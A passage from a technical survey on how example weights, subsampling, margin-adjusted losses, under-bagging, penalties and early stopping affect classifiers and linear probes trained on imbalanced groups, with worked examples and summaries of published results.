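For any $k$, the best intercept is $b=\tfrac12\ln 9\approx 1.1$, so the boundary lies at $-1.1/k$. The weight moves the boundary 55% of the way from the midpoint to the common example at $k=2$, but only 11% at $k=10$ and 1% at $k=100$.

Because $k$ grows roughly like $\ln t$, the decline is slow. If $k$ were exactly $\ln t$, the shift would be 16% after a thousand steps and still 8% after a million. A probe trained for a realistic time without a penalty may well retain part of the effect of the weights.

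Weights also affect how quickly training approaches its limit. Xu and colleagues bound the remaining gap by a quantity proportional to $1/\ln t$. This bound is smaller when the weights are concentrated on the support vectors. If the exceptions are the hard examples near the boundary, upweighting them could help training converge faster to a classifier that doesn't depend on the weights.

### Why a penalty or early stopping restores the effect

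An L2 penalty stops the margins from growing. In the example with two points, adding $\lambda k^2$ to the loss gives these solutions:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Coefficient $k$ | Shift towards the common example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 18% |
| 0.000001 | 12.4 | 9% |

Early stopping does much the same by ending training while $k$ is still small. Xu and colleagues name both as ways to keep weights effective, but warn that accuracy on new data need not improve, since either one also changes the margins. A penalty has to be fairly strong to help here. A token one, added only so that the software converges, leaves the classifier close to the limit. (Weights also keep an effect without any penalty when no linear classifier fits the whole training set.)

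### Equal settings can mean unequal penalties

Some software specifies the penalty in a way that makes balancing methods hard to compare. The logistic regression in scikit-learn, for example, multiplies the summed loss by a constant $C$ and adds a fixed penalty:

$$C\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Dividing by $C$ and by the sum of the weights $W$ turns this into a weighted average loss plus $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, with

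$$\lambda=\frac{1}{2CW}.$$

The scale of the weights still affects the strength of the penalty, and at a fixed $C$ so does the number of examples. Subsampling from 1,000 statements to 200 makes the penalty five times as strong.

| Training set | Sum of weights | Penalty relative to ordinary training | $C$ that gives the same penalty as $C=1$ in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, no weights | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
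| Subsampled to 200 | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Weights 5 and 0.56 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights 9 and 1 | 1,800 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Weights 20 and 2.2 | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the default $C$, subsampling and reweighting with weights of 20 and 2.2 also differ in penalty strength by a factor of 20. The reweighted probe has the weaker penalty, and weights matter least when the penalty is weak. If subsampling performs better, the difference in penalty may be the whole reason.

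Scaling the weights to average 1, which scikit-learn's "balanced" setting does automatically, fixes half of the problem. Multiplying $C$ by 5 after subsampling fixes the other half. However, an equal penalty is not necessarily the fairest choice, because smaller training sets often need a stronger one. Tuning $C$ separately for each method, using worst-group accuracy on held-out data, is safer.

Early stopping has a similar problem, because the same number of passes gives the two probes different numbers of training steps. With batches of 20, ten passes take 500 steps for the reweighted probe, which trains on 1,000 statements, but only 100 for the subsampled probe, which trains on 200.

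### Subsampling changes how much there is to memorize

Subsampling amounts to giving the discarded examples a weight of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the shift never becomes negligible, and the results about positive weights don't apply. The maximum-margin classifier of the smaller set no longer has to fit the discarded examples, so it can be quite different from that of the full set.

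Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain why it should also be better for the small groups. Each example in their model has a core feature (the label plus noise), a spurious feature (the attribute plus noise) and $N$ features of pure noise. The label and the attribute agree in two large groups and disagree in two small ones.

With enough noise features, every training example has a noise vector nearly at right angles to all the others. Adding a multiple of that vector to $\theta$ memorizes the example, meaning that it raises that example's margin and hardly affects the margin of any other, including new ones. If the noise vector has length $s$, raising the margin by $d$ in this way adds $d^2/s^2$ to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Since the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ that gives every example a margin of at least 1, maximizing the margin favours solutions that need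 little memorization.

A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has to memorize just the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues show that its $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ can be as low as a constant plus a multiple of $n_{\min}$, which in their notation is the total size of both small groups. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorize every example for which that feature is too noisy. These examples make up a fixed share of the training set, so $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is at least a multiple of $n$. If the small groups are small enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature therefore has the smaller norm.

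Their first theorem makes this precise. If $N$ is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, with high probability, under these conditions:

- the large groups together contain at least 2,000 times as many examples as the small ones, which number at least 100;
- the core feature's noise has a variance of at least 1;
- the spurious feature's noise has a variance of at most $1/(16\ln(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the total size of the large groups;
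- the noise features have a total variance of at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

With no noise features and unlimited data, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter, even if the groups are just as unbalanced and the spurious feature has no noise.

These conditions are extreme, requiring at least 200,000 examples in the large groups and a spurious feature whose noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06 or less when its two average values are 2 apart. The theorem does not directly cover a set of 1,000 statements with a ratio of 9 to 1.

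The argument about memorization can be applied to that case, though, if the features are simple enough. Suppose the probe has one feature for negation and one for the truth signal that is right for 85% of the statements in every group. Both take the values 1 and −1, and each statement also has its own noise vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Let $a$ be the coefficient of the negation feature, with its sign chosen so that a positive $a$ supports the negation rule, and let $b$ be the coefficient of the truth signal. Both cues are right for 765 statements, only negation for 135, only the truth signal for 85, and neither for 15. Bringing every margin up to 1 by memorization makes $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ equal to

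$$a^2+b^2+765(1-a-b)^2+135(1-a+b)^2+85(1+a-b)^2+15(1+a+b)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a\approx0.59$ and $b\approx0.37$. Negation has the larger coefficient, so the probe follows it whenever the cues disagree. On new statements, the probe scores 0% in both small groups. Reweighting can't help, because each margin must be at least 1 whatever the positive weights are.

Subsampling to 200 statements changes the four counts to 85, 15, 85 and 15. The minimum moves to $a=0$ and $b\approx0.70$, and the probe scores 85% in every group.

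In this model, the outcome depends only on whether the statements that negation alone gets right outnumber those that the truth signal alone gets right. Before subsampling they do, by 135 to 85. Discarding 334 of the 900 statements in the large groups would reverse this, so two thirds of the data could stay and the groups need not be fully balanced. Real activations are less tidy, but the example suggests that partial subsampling is worth trying when data are scarce.

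### The largest of many draws lies farther out

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer a different explanation that doesn't involve memorization. They begin with two classes of unequal size and a single feature. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest value in the lower class and the lowest value in the upper class. Its position therefore depends on each class's most extreme examples, which tend to be further out in the larger class.

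For a normal distribution, one draw in 900 lies more than 3.06 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 100 lies more than 2.33 above it. With 900 examples in one class and 100 in the other, the boundary therefore moves towards the small class by about half the difference, or 0.37 standard deviations. If each class mean is three standard deviations from the midpoint, the small class's error rises from 0.13% to about 0.4%. Subsampling makes the expected extremes of the two classes equal, so the boundary varies around the midpoint.

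The effect nearly disappears for distributions without tails. In a uniform distribution of width 1, the largest of 900 draws is on average about 0.001 below the upper end, and the largest of 100 is about 0.01 below it, so the boundary moves by less than 0.005. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling has no reliable advantage in such cases, and that the probability of ordinary training doing at least as well stays above a fixed positive number.

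The theorems show the direction of the effect better than its size. For normal distributions, the bounds guarantee a lower worst-class error for subsampling only if the large class is more than 16 million times the size of the small one. The error rates are also small, because one-feature data are separable only when the classes are far apart.

With a spurious attribute, unequal group sizes change the direction of the boundary as well as its position. Chaudhuri and colleagues give all four groups the same round distribution, shifted by the label and by the attribute. A small group and the large group with the same label then form two clouds of points, with centres separated by the attribute's shift. If the large cloud's radius exceeds the small one's by more than that distance, the large cloud surrounds the small one. The small groups' points then have no influence on the maximum-margin classifier,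 which becomes the one that would be best if those groups did not exist. Subsampling gives a lower worst-group error in this case. If the difference in radius is negligible compared with the attribute's shift, as with uniform distributions, ordinary training finds the classifier that ignores the attribute.

For normal distributions with 450 and 50 examples per group, the difference in radius is roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The result therefore covers attributes that shift the features only slightly, while Sagawa and colleagues' theorem requires a shift of more than 30 standard deviations. Many real attributes probably lie in between, where neither theorem applies. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers both reweighting and ordinary training. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare subsampling only with ordinary training, but their conclusions carry over to reweighting because it has the same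 limit as ordinary training.

### Losses that keep all the data

*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) summarizes earlier work on separable data with more features than examples, where subsampling and a support vector machine with a larger margin for the small class have each raised accuracy on that class.

The loss that Kini and colleagues propose has the same effect in ordinary gradient training. It adjusts the logistic loss in three ways:

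$$\omega\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{\iota-\Delta m}\big)\approx e^{-(\Delta m-\iota-\ln\omega)}\quad\text{for large } m.$$

The weight $\omega$ and the added term $\iota$ both shift the margin by a fixed amount, so their effects fade as the margins grow. The factor $\Delta$ multiplies the margin, so its effect persists. Kini and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the margins the classifier must achieve on the two classes are inversely proportional to their factors. In the example with points at $+1$ and $-1$, halving $\Delta$ for the rare point permanently puts the boundary at $-1/3$.

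Kini and colleagues extend the method to groups, though they caution that the settings are then harder to interpret as ratios of margins. In the example with negation and truth signals, requiring a margin of $r$ from the small groups and 1 from the large ones replaces the 1 in the last two brackets of the formula with $r$. The probe then follows the truth signal for any $r$ between about 1.6 and 51, and scores 85% in every group without discarding any statements. The range is this wide because the probe has only two cues to use, and it would probably be much narrower for real activations.

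Early in training, the method reduces the small group's influence. That group needs the smaller factor $\Delta$, which acts exactly like a weight while all margins are still near zero. Kini and colleagues use the added term $\iota$ to compensate until the margins have grown. Their loss also raised worst-group accuracy from 68.1% to 76.7% in a neural network trained on all of Waterbirds.

Wang and colleagues leave the weights alone and change the tail of the loss. They replace the exponential decline with a slower one such as $1/m^\alpha$, for which

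$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha}=\Big(\frac{m}{w^{1/\alpha}}\Big)^{-\alpha}.$$

The weight now divides the margin, so its effect no longer fades. With $\alpha=1$ and a weight of 9, the boundary between the two points settles at $-1/2$. Rosset and colleagues had listed $1/m$ among the losses that do not necessarily lead to the maximum-margin classifier, and this property makes it useful here.

Weights larger than inverse-frequency weights work better for this loss. Wang and colleagues study a model with far more features than examples, where one class is $\tau$ times as large as the other. With $\alpha=1$, they find that the ratio of the classes' total influence on $\theta$ is proportional to $\tau/w^{1/3}$, so a weight $w$ of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class balances them, or 729 for a ratio of 9 to 1. They prove that the test error then approaches zero as the dataset and the number of features grow,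 provided that the classes are far enough apart. In the same model, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least one eighth if the imbalance is severe.

In their tests on neural networks, this loss beat reweighted cross-entropy (the standard exponential-tailed loss) by up to nine percentage points, although ordinary cross-entropy on subsampled data also performed strongly. Margin-adjusted losses can take a lot of tuning. On photographs of cats and dogs, the loss of Kini and colleagues scored 58.6% with the published range of settings and about ten points more after a wider search.

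## Theory of limited data: how large the weights should be

With unlimited data, inverse-frequency weights are exactly right. If a classifier fits its training set perfectly, the weights eventually stop mattering. Between these extremes, when a classifier has somewhat fewer features than examples, weights do matter, but the best weight can be larger or smaller than the inverse frequency, depending on which error the researcher wants to reduce.

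### The weight that equalizes two classes' errors

Stromberg and colleagues calculate this weight for two classes of unequal size. The smaller class makes up a share $\pi$ of the $n$ examples. Each example has $d$ features, normally distributed around $\mu$ in the smaller class and $-\mu$ in the larger one, with independent noise of variance 1. The length of $\mu$ is the signal strength $s$, so the class means lie $2s$ standard deviations apart. The classifier is linear and minimizes the squared loss without a penalty. The loss is $(m-1)^2/2$ for an example with margin $m$, multiplied by $c$ if the example belongs to the smaller class.

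If $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed feature-to-example ratio $\delta=d/n$ below 1, four equations in four unknowns determine both error rates. The two rates are equal at the weight

$$c^*=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual inverse-frequency weight. The second term is zero for equal classes and grows with $\delta$. With $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\text{maj}}$ for the class sizes, the formula simplifies to

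$$c^*=\frac{n_{\text{maj}}-d/2}{n_{\min}-d/2}.$$

The weight is the ratio of the larger class size to the smaller, after subtracting half the number of features from each. With 1,000 examples, 200 of them in the smaller class, and 200 features, both $\delta$ and $\pi$ are 0.2, and the weight is $700/100=7$ instead of $800/200=4$.

The weight has to be larger because a classifier fits heavily weighted examples more closely. Under the squared loss, including an example in training multiplies the gap between its margin and the target of 1 by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. Leaving the intercept aside, the leverages add up to the number of features, and at $c^*$ each class accounts for half of that total. In the example, the average leverage is therefore 100/200 = 0.5 in the smaller class and 100/800 = 0.125 in the larger one.

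The intercept settles where the weighted gaps of the two classes balance. If training shrank all gaps equally, a weight of 4 on the smaller class would balance them. But training leaves 50% of the gap in the smaller class and 87.5% in the larger one, so the weight has to be $4\times0.875/0.5=7$.

The formula holds only if $\delta<2\pi$, meaning there are fewer features than examples that subsampling would keep. Each example's leverage is at most 1, so 200 examples in the smaller class can't supply half the total leverage when there are more than 400 features. When $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, the smaller class has the higher error at every weight, and Stromberg and colleagues recommend making the weight as large as possible. Their equations don't always support this advice. For $s=2$, $\pi=0.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the smaller class's error is 13.5% at a weight of 4 and 14.4% in the limit of an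 infinite weight.

### Equal errors are not always low errors

Solving the equations for the example with 200 features and a signal strength of 2 gives the following error rates. No classifier could get both below 2.3%.

| Method | Smaller class | Larger class | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (weight 1) | 9.4% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Weight 2.5 | 6.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Weight 4 (inverse frequency) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
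| Weight 7 ($c^*$) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Weight 20 | 6.2% | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary training, then moving the boundary | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Subsampling does badly because it leaves only 400 examples for 200 features. Its error and that of reweighting at $c^*$ follow the same formula,

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-r}}{\sqrt{s^2+r}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples kept, 400, or by the effective sample size under inverse-frequency weights, 640. The gap widens quickly as the features approach the number of examples kept. With 350 features, subsampling has an error of 26% and reweighting one of 10%.

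The choice between weights of 4 and 7 matters much less. Stromberg and colleagues describe the larger weight as strongly better in this example, but it lowers the worst-class error by only about 0.1 percentage points and raises the larger class's error by 1.4. Their proof that $c^*$ is the best weight assumes that the smaller class's error falls with every increase in its weight. Here that error is lowest at a weight just below 7 and then rises. They also note that ordinary training can beat $c^*$ when the classes are far apart, which in this example means a signal strength above about 3.6. Both methods then have worst-class errors below 0.2%.

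The last row of the table is the most useful in practice. When two classes have the same noise, they differ only in their means, so ordinary training finds a good direction but puts the boundary in the wrong place. Moving the boundary after training corrects this without the extra noise that unequal weights add to the direction.

This remedy doesn't work for a spurious attribute, because the direction is wrong. The 1,000 statements about truth and negation, for instance, have classes of equal size, so there is no reason to move the boundary. Stromberg and colleagues note that group weights fit into their framework, but their formula covers only classes.

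### Tests on photographs

Stromberg and colleagues also tried the formula on real images. They fine-tuned an image network, then retrained only its last layer with the squared loss on $n$ other photographs, repeating this ten times for each $n$. In CelebA the label was straight hair, which 21% of the faces had. In CIFAR-10 the label was airplane or truck, and 9% of the images were airplanes.

The network's last layer receives up to 512 features, but most of them carry little information. The researchers therefore set $d$ to the number of principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) needed to capture 99% of the variance, which was three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10.

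With only 20 photographs, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8 for CelebA and 21.5 instead of 10.1 for CIFAR-10. In both cases, the larger weight led to a clearly lower worst-class error. With 1,000 CelebA photographs, the two weights are nearly the same, and neither was the best. For deer and horses, with nine components and 20 photographs, the formula has no solution, and the errors were not equal at any weight up to 60.

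These tests support using a larger weight for very small samples more strongly than they support the exact formula. A sample of 20 CIFAR-10 photographs contains only one or two airplanes, and the 99% cutoff is a rule of thumb. If $d$ were 512, the formula would have no solution for any of these small samples. A classifier with 512 features could fit all 20 targets exactly if it trained for long enough, and the weights would then have no effect. They probably had an effect here because training was short, at about 30 passes through the data.

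### Why overfitting hurts the smaller class more

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, use the same model of the data to study logistic regression and maximum-margin classifiers. They compare the scores a classifier gives to its training examples with those it gives to new ones. (A score is the number whose sign determines the label.)

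One simulation used a maximum-margin classifier trained on 10,000 examples, 15% of them from the smaller class, with 4,000 features each. On new examples, the scores of each class followed a normal distribution. On the training examples, they followed the same distribution, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin was exactly at the margin instead. More than half of the smaller class's training examples were moved to the margin in this way.

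The number of features per training example limits how much the classifier can shift its training scores in total. Shifting the scores of a small class uses little of this total because the class has few examples. The largest margin therefore comes from a boundary close to the smaller class's mean, where many of its training examples need a shift. New examples from that class get no such shift, so many fall on the wrong side. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern of scores in gene-activity measurements, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews. When the data are not separable, overfitting changes the training scores more gradually, much as leverage does under the squared loss.

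Their results also limit how widely the weight of 7 applies. At a signal strength of 2, their condition for separable data holds whenever there are fewer than about 20 examples per feature, and the worked example has five. A logistic regression without a penalty would therefore fit all 1,000 labels, and the weights would eventually stop affecting it. The weights still matter with the squared loss because it is zero only when every example has a margin of exactly 1, and 200 features can't achieve that for 1,000 examples at once.

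Requiring a larger margin for the smaller class helps when the data are separable, but Lyu and colleagues prove that it changes only the intercept, which has the same effect as moving the boundary after training. The best ratio of margins grows roughly with $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, so a class that is four times rarer needs about twice the ratio.

The analysis also covers the case where the smaller class becomes ever rarer as the data grow. If the signal is strong enough, both error rates approach zero even with equal margins. With a moderate signal, equal margins give an error rate of nearly 100% on the smaller class, while a suitable ratio of margins brings both error rates close to zero. If the signal is too weak, no ratio does better than guessing.

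Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, also find that imbalance acts mainly on the intercept. They keep the number of features and the smaller class fixed and let the larger class grow without limit. The intercept of logistic regression then tends to minus infinity, but the other coefficients converge to finite values that depend on the smaller class only through its mean. More data from the larger class therefore improve the estimate of its distribution, but once that distribution is well estimated, they no longer change the direction of the boundary.

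### When smaller weights are better

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) recommend the opposite of what Stromberg and colleagues do. In *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, they argue that inverse-frequency weights are usually too strong for small samples because they make the result depend too much on a few examples.

They derive this for linear regression with two groups. The outcome depends on $d$ features in the same way in both groups, but the groups have different intercepts, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The model has only one intercept and doesn't know which group an example belongs to. Group 1 has a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training set and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the test set, and the weights make it count as if its share were $p$. For large samples, the expected squared error is approximately the noise variance $\sigma^2$ plus

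$$\underbrace{\big[p_{\text{te}}(1-p)^2+(1-p_{\text{te}})p^2\big](a_1-a_0)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2\Big[\frac{p^2}{p_{\text{tr}}}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p_{\text{tr}}}\Big]\frac{d+1}{n}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bias term is smallest when $p$ equals the test share. The variance term is smallest when $p$ equals the training share, which means no weighting at all. The best compromise is

$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{te}}+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{d+1}{n}\cdot\Big(\frac{\sigma}{a_1-a_0}\Big)^2\cdot\frac{1}{p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}.$$

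The best weighted share for a group always lies between its share of the training data and its share of the test data. It moves towards the training share when there are many features, few examples or much noise, and towards the test share when the groups differ more.

Take 1,000 examples and 200 features again, with a training share of 0.2 and a test share of 0.5. If the noise variance and the difference in intercepts are both 1, $\eta$ is about 1.26 and $p^*$ about 0.33. The best weight on the smaller group is then 2, not the 4 that would balance the groups. The bias and variance terms add up to 0.50 at a weight of 2, 0.56 at a weight of 4 and 0.54 without weights, so full reweighting is worse than none. If the intercepts differ by 2, the best weight rises to 3.

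The two recommendations differ mainly because they minimize different errors. Stromberg and colleagues want the lowest error in the worst class, while Holstege and colleagues want the lowest average error when both groups count equally. Even within the model of Stromberg and colleagues, whether the best weight is above or below 4 depends on which error is minimized. In the table above, a weight of about 2.5 gives the lowest average error, and one just below 7 gives the lowest worst-class error.

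The models also differ. In Stromberg and colleagues' model, the two sets of examples are the classes, and the weight has to correct a boundary that overfitting has shifted. In the regression model, no single intercept can fit both groups, and the weight only sets the compromise between them.

Since $\eta$ is unknown for real data, Holstege and colleagues tune the weights on a held-out part of the training set. They start from inverse-frequency weights and fit the classifier, then adjust the group weights in the direction that lowers the reweighted loss on the held-out part, refit, and repeat.

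They added this step to five existing methods, including reweighting, subsampling and *Just Train Twice*, and retrained the last layers of networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. With five runs each, the step improved the target accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset at a lenient 10% significance level, and in eight at the 5% level. Only five of the gains exceeded one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points.

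The gains were larger on Waterbirds, which has the smallest groups. When Holstege and colleagues shrank CelebA, the benefit for reweighting peaked at about 10% of the data. It was smaller at 5%, probably because the held-out set had become too small to choose weights reliably. This is an obstacle for probes, because the training sets that would benefit most from tuned weights also have the fewest examples for tuning them.

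### Discarding some and weighting the rest

*Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) studies ways to combine subsampling and reweighting. Each strategy repeats every example of the smaller class $c$ times and randomly discards examples of the larger class until the two totals match. Setting $c=1$ gives plain subsampling, and setting $c=n_{\text{maj}}/n_{\min}$ keeps every example, which is equivalent to reweighting. With 200 and 800 examples, $c=2$ means counting each of the 200 twice and keeping 400 of the 800.

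For linear support vector machines with about as many features as examples, Loffredo and colleagues calculated the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of every such mixture. Plain subsampling was never best in the cases they tested. Keeping all the data was best when the imbalance was mild, and a mixture was best when it was severe. Experiments with handwritten digits showed the same pattern. They expect the best mixture to also depend on dataset size, how similar the classes are and the margin setting, so there is no general rule for choosing $c$.

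Leverage probably explains why discarding data can help, although Loffredo and colleagues don't give this explanation. Under severe imbalance, full reweighting puts a very large weight on a few examples. The classifier fits those closely, and the boundary ends up too near the smaller class. A mixture needs a smaller weight, so the classifier fits the two classes more evenly. If this is right, tuning the weight on the full dataset should work about as well as a mixture, without discarding any data.

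### Averaging over many subsamples

Another way to use the discarded examples is under-bagging, which draws many subsamples, trains a classifier on each and averages their scores. Every subsample contains the whole smaller class and a different random part of the larger one, so with enough subsamples, training covers all the data.

Takahashi (2024), in *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, compares this with a single subsample and with reweighting, for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The two classes are again equally noisy and differ only in their means. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed closely with its results. With $K$ subsamples and the boundary in the middle, the error in both classes is

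$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{q+v/K}}\right).$$

Here $m$ measures how well the coefficients align with the true difference between the classes, $q$ is the squared size of the averaged coefficients, and $v$ is the variance of the coefficients from one subsample to the next. The noise in each feature has standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging shrinks the variance term and leaves $m$ and $q$ unchanged, so more subsamples always help, with diminishing returns.

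Under-bagging keeps improving as the larger class grows, whereas a single subsample doesn't, because it never uses the additional examples. The gain from under-bagging is greatest when the smaller class has few examples relative to the number of features and the larger class has many more. It is also large near the point where the subsamples become separable, because the classifiers differ most there when the penalty is weak. These gains don't contradict the worst-case result of Chatterji and colleagues that majority data cannot replace minority data, because both classes have the same simple shape in Takahashi's model.

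Reweighting the full dataset performed within roughly 1% of under-bagging, but only after Takahashi had tuned both weights and the penalty. With inverse-frequency weights and a fixed penalty, performance collapsed as the larger class grew. The best weight for the larger class was sometimes less than a tenth of the inverse-frequency weight.

A test with images of clothing gave similar results. Takahashi used 50 images of T-shirts and between 51 and 3,000 of shirts, with 784 pixels as features. The default weights did worse each time the larger class grew, while tuned weights performed about as well as under-bagging. But tuning them took 400 more labelled images, eight times the number of T-shirts in the training set. Under-bagging has no weights to tune, and training a few dozen linear probes instead of one takes little extra compute.

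The penalty can matter more than any of these choices. In Takahashi's model, a very strong penalty gives the best direction for balanced data, which is the difference between the two class means. In the example with 200 and 800 examples, 200 features and a signal strength of 2, a single subsample then has an error of about 3.0% if the boundary equalizes the two errors. Averaging over many subsamples lowers this to about 2.7%, because it replaces the mean of 200 majority examples with the mean of all 800. Without a penalty, the error was 9.1% with subsampling and 5.5% with the best weight. Such a strong penalty works this well only because the noise is the same in every direction, which is rarely true of a network's activations.

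## Controlled experiments on model size, regularization and training length

In theory, example weights lose their effect when a linear classifier fits its training set perfectly and trains for long enough without regularization. In experiments that change one training condition at a time, neural networks mostly behave the same way, but the weights often continue to have an effect for longer than people normally train.

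### Class weights over a thousand passes

Byrd and Lipton (2019) ran an early test in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (first released in 2018). They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes through the data. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats, with nine random seeds each, and recorded the share of test images the network labelled as dogs.

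Early in training, this share followed the weights, but after enough passes most of the weightings gave about the same share as no weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label came from a majority vote of nine networks, which cancels much of the random disagreement. Still, even extreme weights seem to have changed the final predictions little more than a new seed did.

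The effect of the weights faded slowly, and the shares began to converge only long after the networks had fitted every training image. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to fade. Weights can therefore have a considerable effect at normal training lengths.

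The results were similar with the Adam optimizer, with cars and trucks instead of cats and dogs, and when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. But when they subsampled the training set by discarding most of the cats or most of the dogs, the networks favoured the larger class even at the end of training, and weights that should have compensated for this did not. All of these experiments concern classes and contain no spurious attribute, so they don't measure worst-group accuracy.

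*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, found that the effect of weights of up to 128 to 1 faded after about 230 passes through the training data. Vo also tested weighting within classes, by grouping cats with dogs as "animals" and cars with trucks as "vehicles" and making one member of a pair rarer. All the methods scored about 50% on new images, which is chance level for a task that simple networks normally handle well. The set-up was probably faulty, so this result is only weak evidence that weighting within classes doesn't help.

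### Penalties, batch normalization and dropout

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 preserved part of the weights' effect. They attribute this to the penalty keeping the network's parameters small, as it does in a linear classifier. Dropout switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step but doesn't penalize large parameters, and the weights' effect faded as it did without dropout.

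Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch, also changed the effect of the importance weights. In a ResNet, a standard type of image network, the weights still influenced the predictions after 1,000 passes through the training data, but this influence disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization. They could not fully explain this, since the parameters of the final layer grew large either way.

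They regard the penalty's role as a practical problem because, if the effect of a weight depends on the penalty, a researcher who sets a weight of 9 does not know how strong the correction will be. But they tested only one penalty strength, 0.001. Vo used the same coefficient and found that it preserved some of the weights' effect on equal classes but didn't help weights correct an actual imbalance. Later experiments on image networks needed coefficients of 0.1 or 1, so 0.001 may have been too weak.

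### Why weights help early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied training before the effect of the weights fades. They trained a small convolutional network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

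They explain the order with a simplified model that uses the squared loss and treats each training example's features as free parameters. The time the model needs to learn a distinction is proportional to

$$T=\frac{1}{\sigma\lambda},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the training labels and $\lambda$ is the effect of the weights. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt R$ times larger for the distinction between common classes. With $R=10$ and no weights, separating the rare classes therefore takes 3.2 times as long. Weights proportional to one over the square root of the class frequency cancel this difference. Full inverse-frequency weights would overshoot according to the same formula, and the model would separate the rare classes 3.2 times sooner than the common ones. Whatever the weights, it ends up fitting all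 the labels perfectly.

The overshoot was not obvious in the digit experiment, which used full weights. The model also can't predict accuracy on new examples, because its features don't depend on any input. It does explain why ordinary training is especially bad for small groups when it stops early. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports the same delay in a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The smaller a group's share of the data (30%, 10% or 1%), the later its training accuracy reached 90%.

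In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues measured how early stopping and strong regularization penalties affect the worst group, with and without balancing. They balanced the groups with group DRO, which targets the worst group, instead of fixed weights. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
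| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, regularization made ordinary training perform worse on the smallest groups and group DRO perform much better. A regularized network can't fit every example, so its performance on each group depends on how heavily the loss weights that group. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, group DRO did 17 points better than ordinary training at convergence, even though both networks fitted the training set perfectly. This is an exception to their conclusion that group DRO does no better at convergence.

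The penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than the usual coefficient of 0.0001. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help BERT, but early stopping did. Regularization also didn't remove all overfitting. In the Waterbirds network with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

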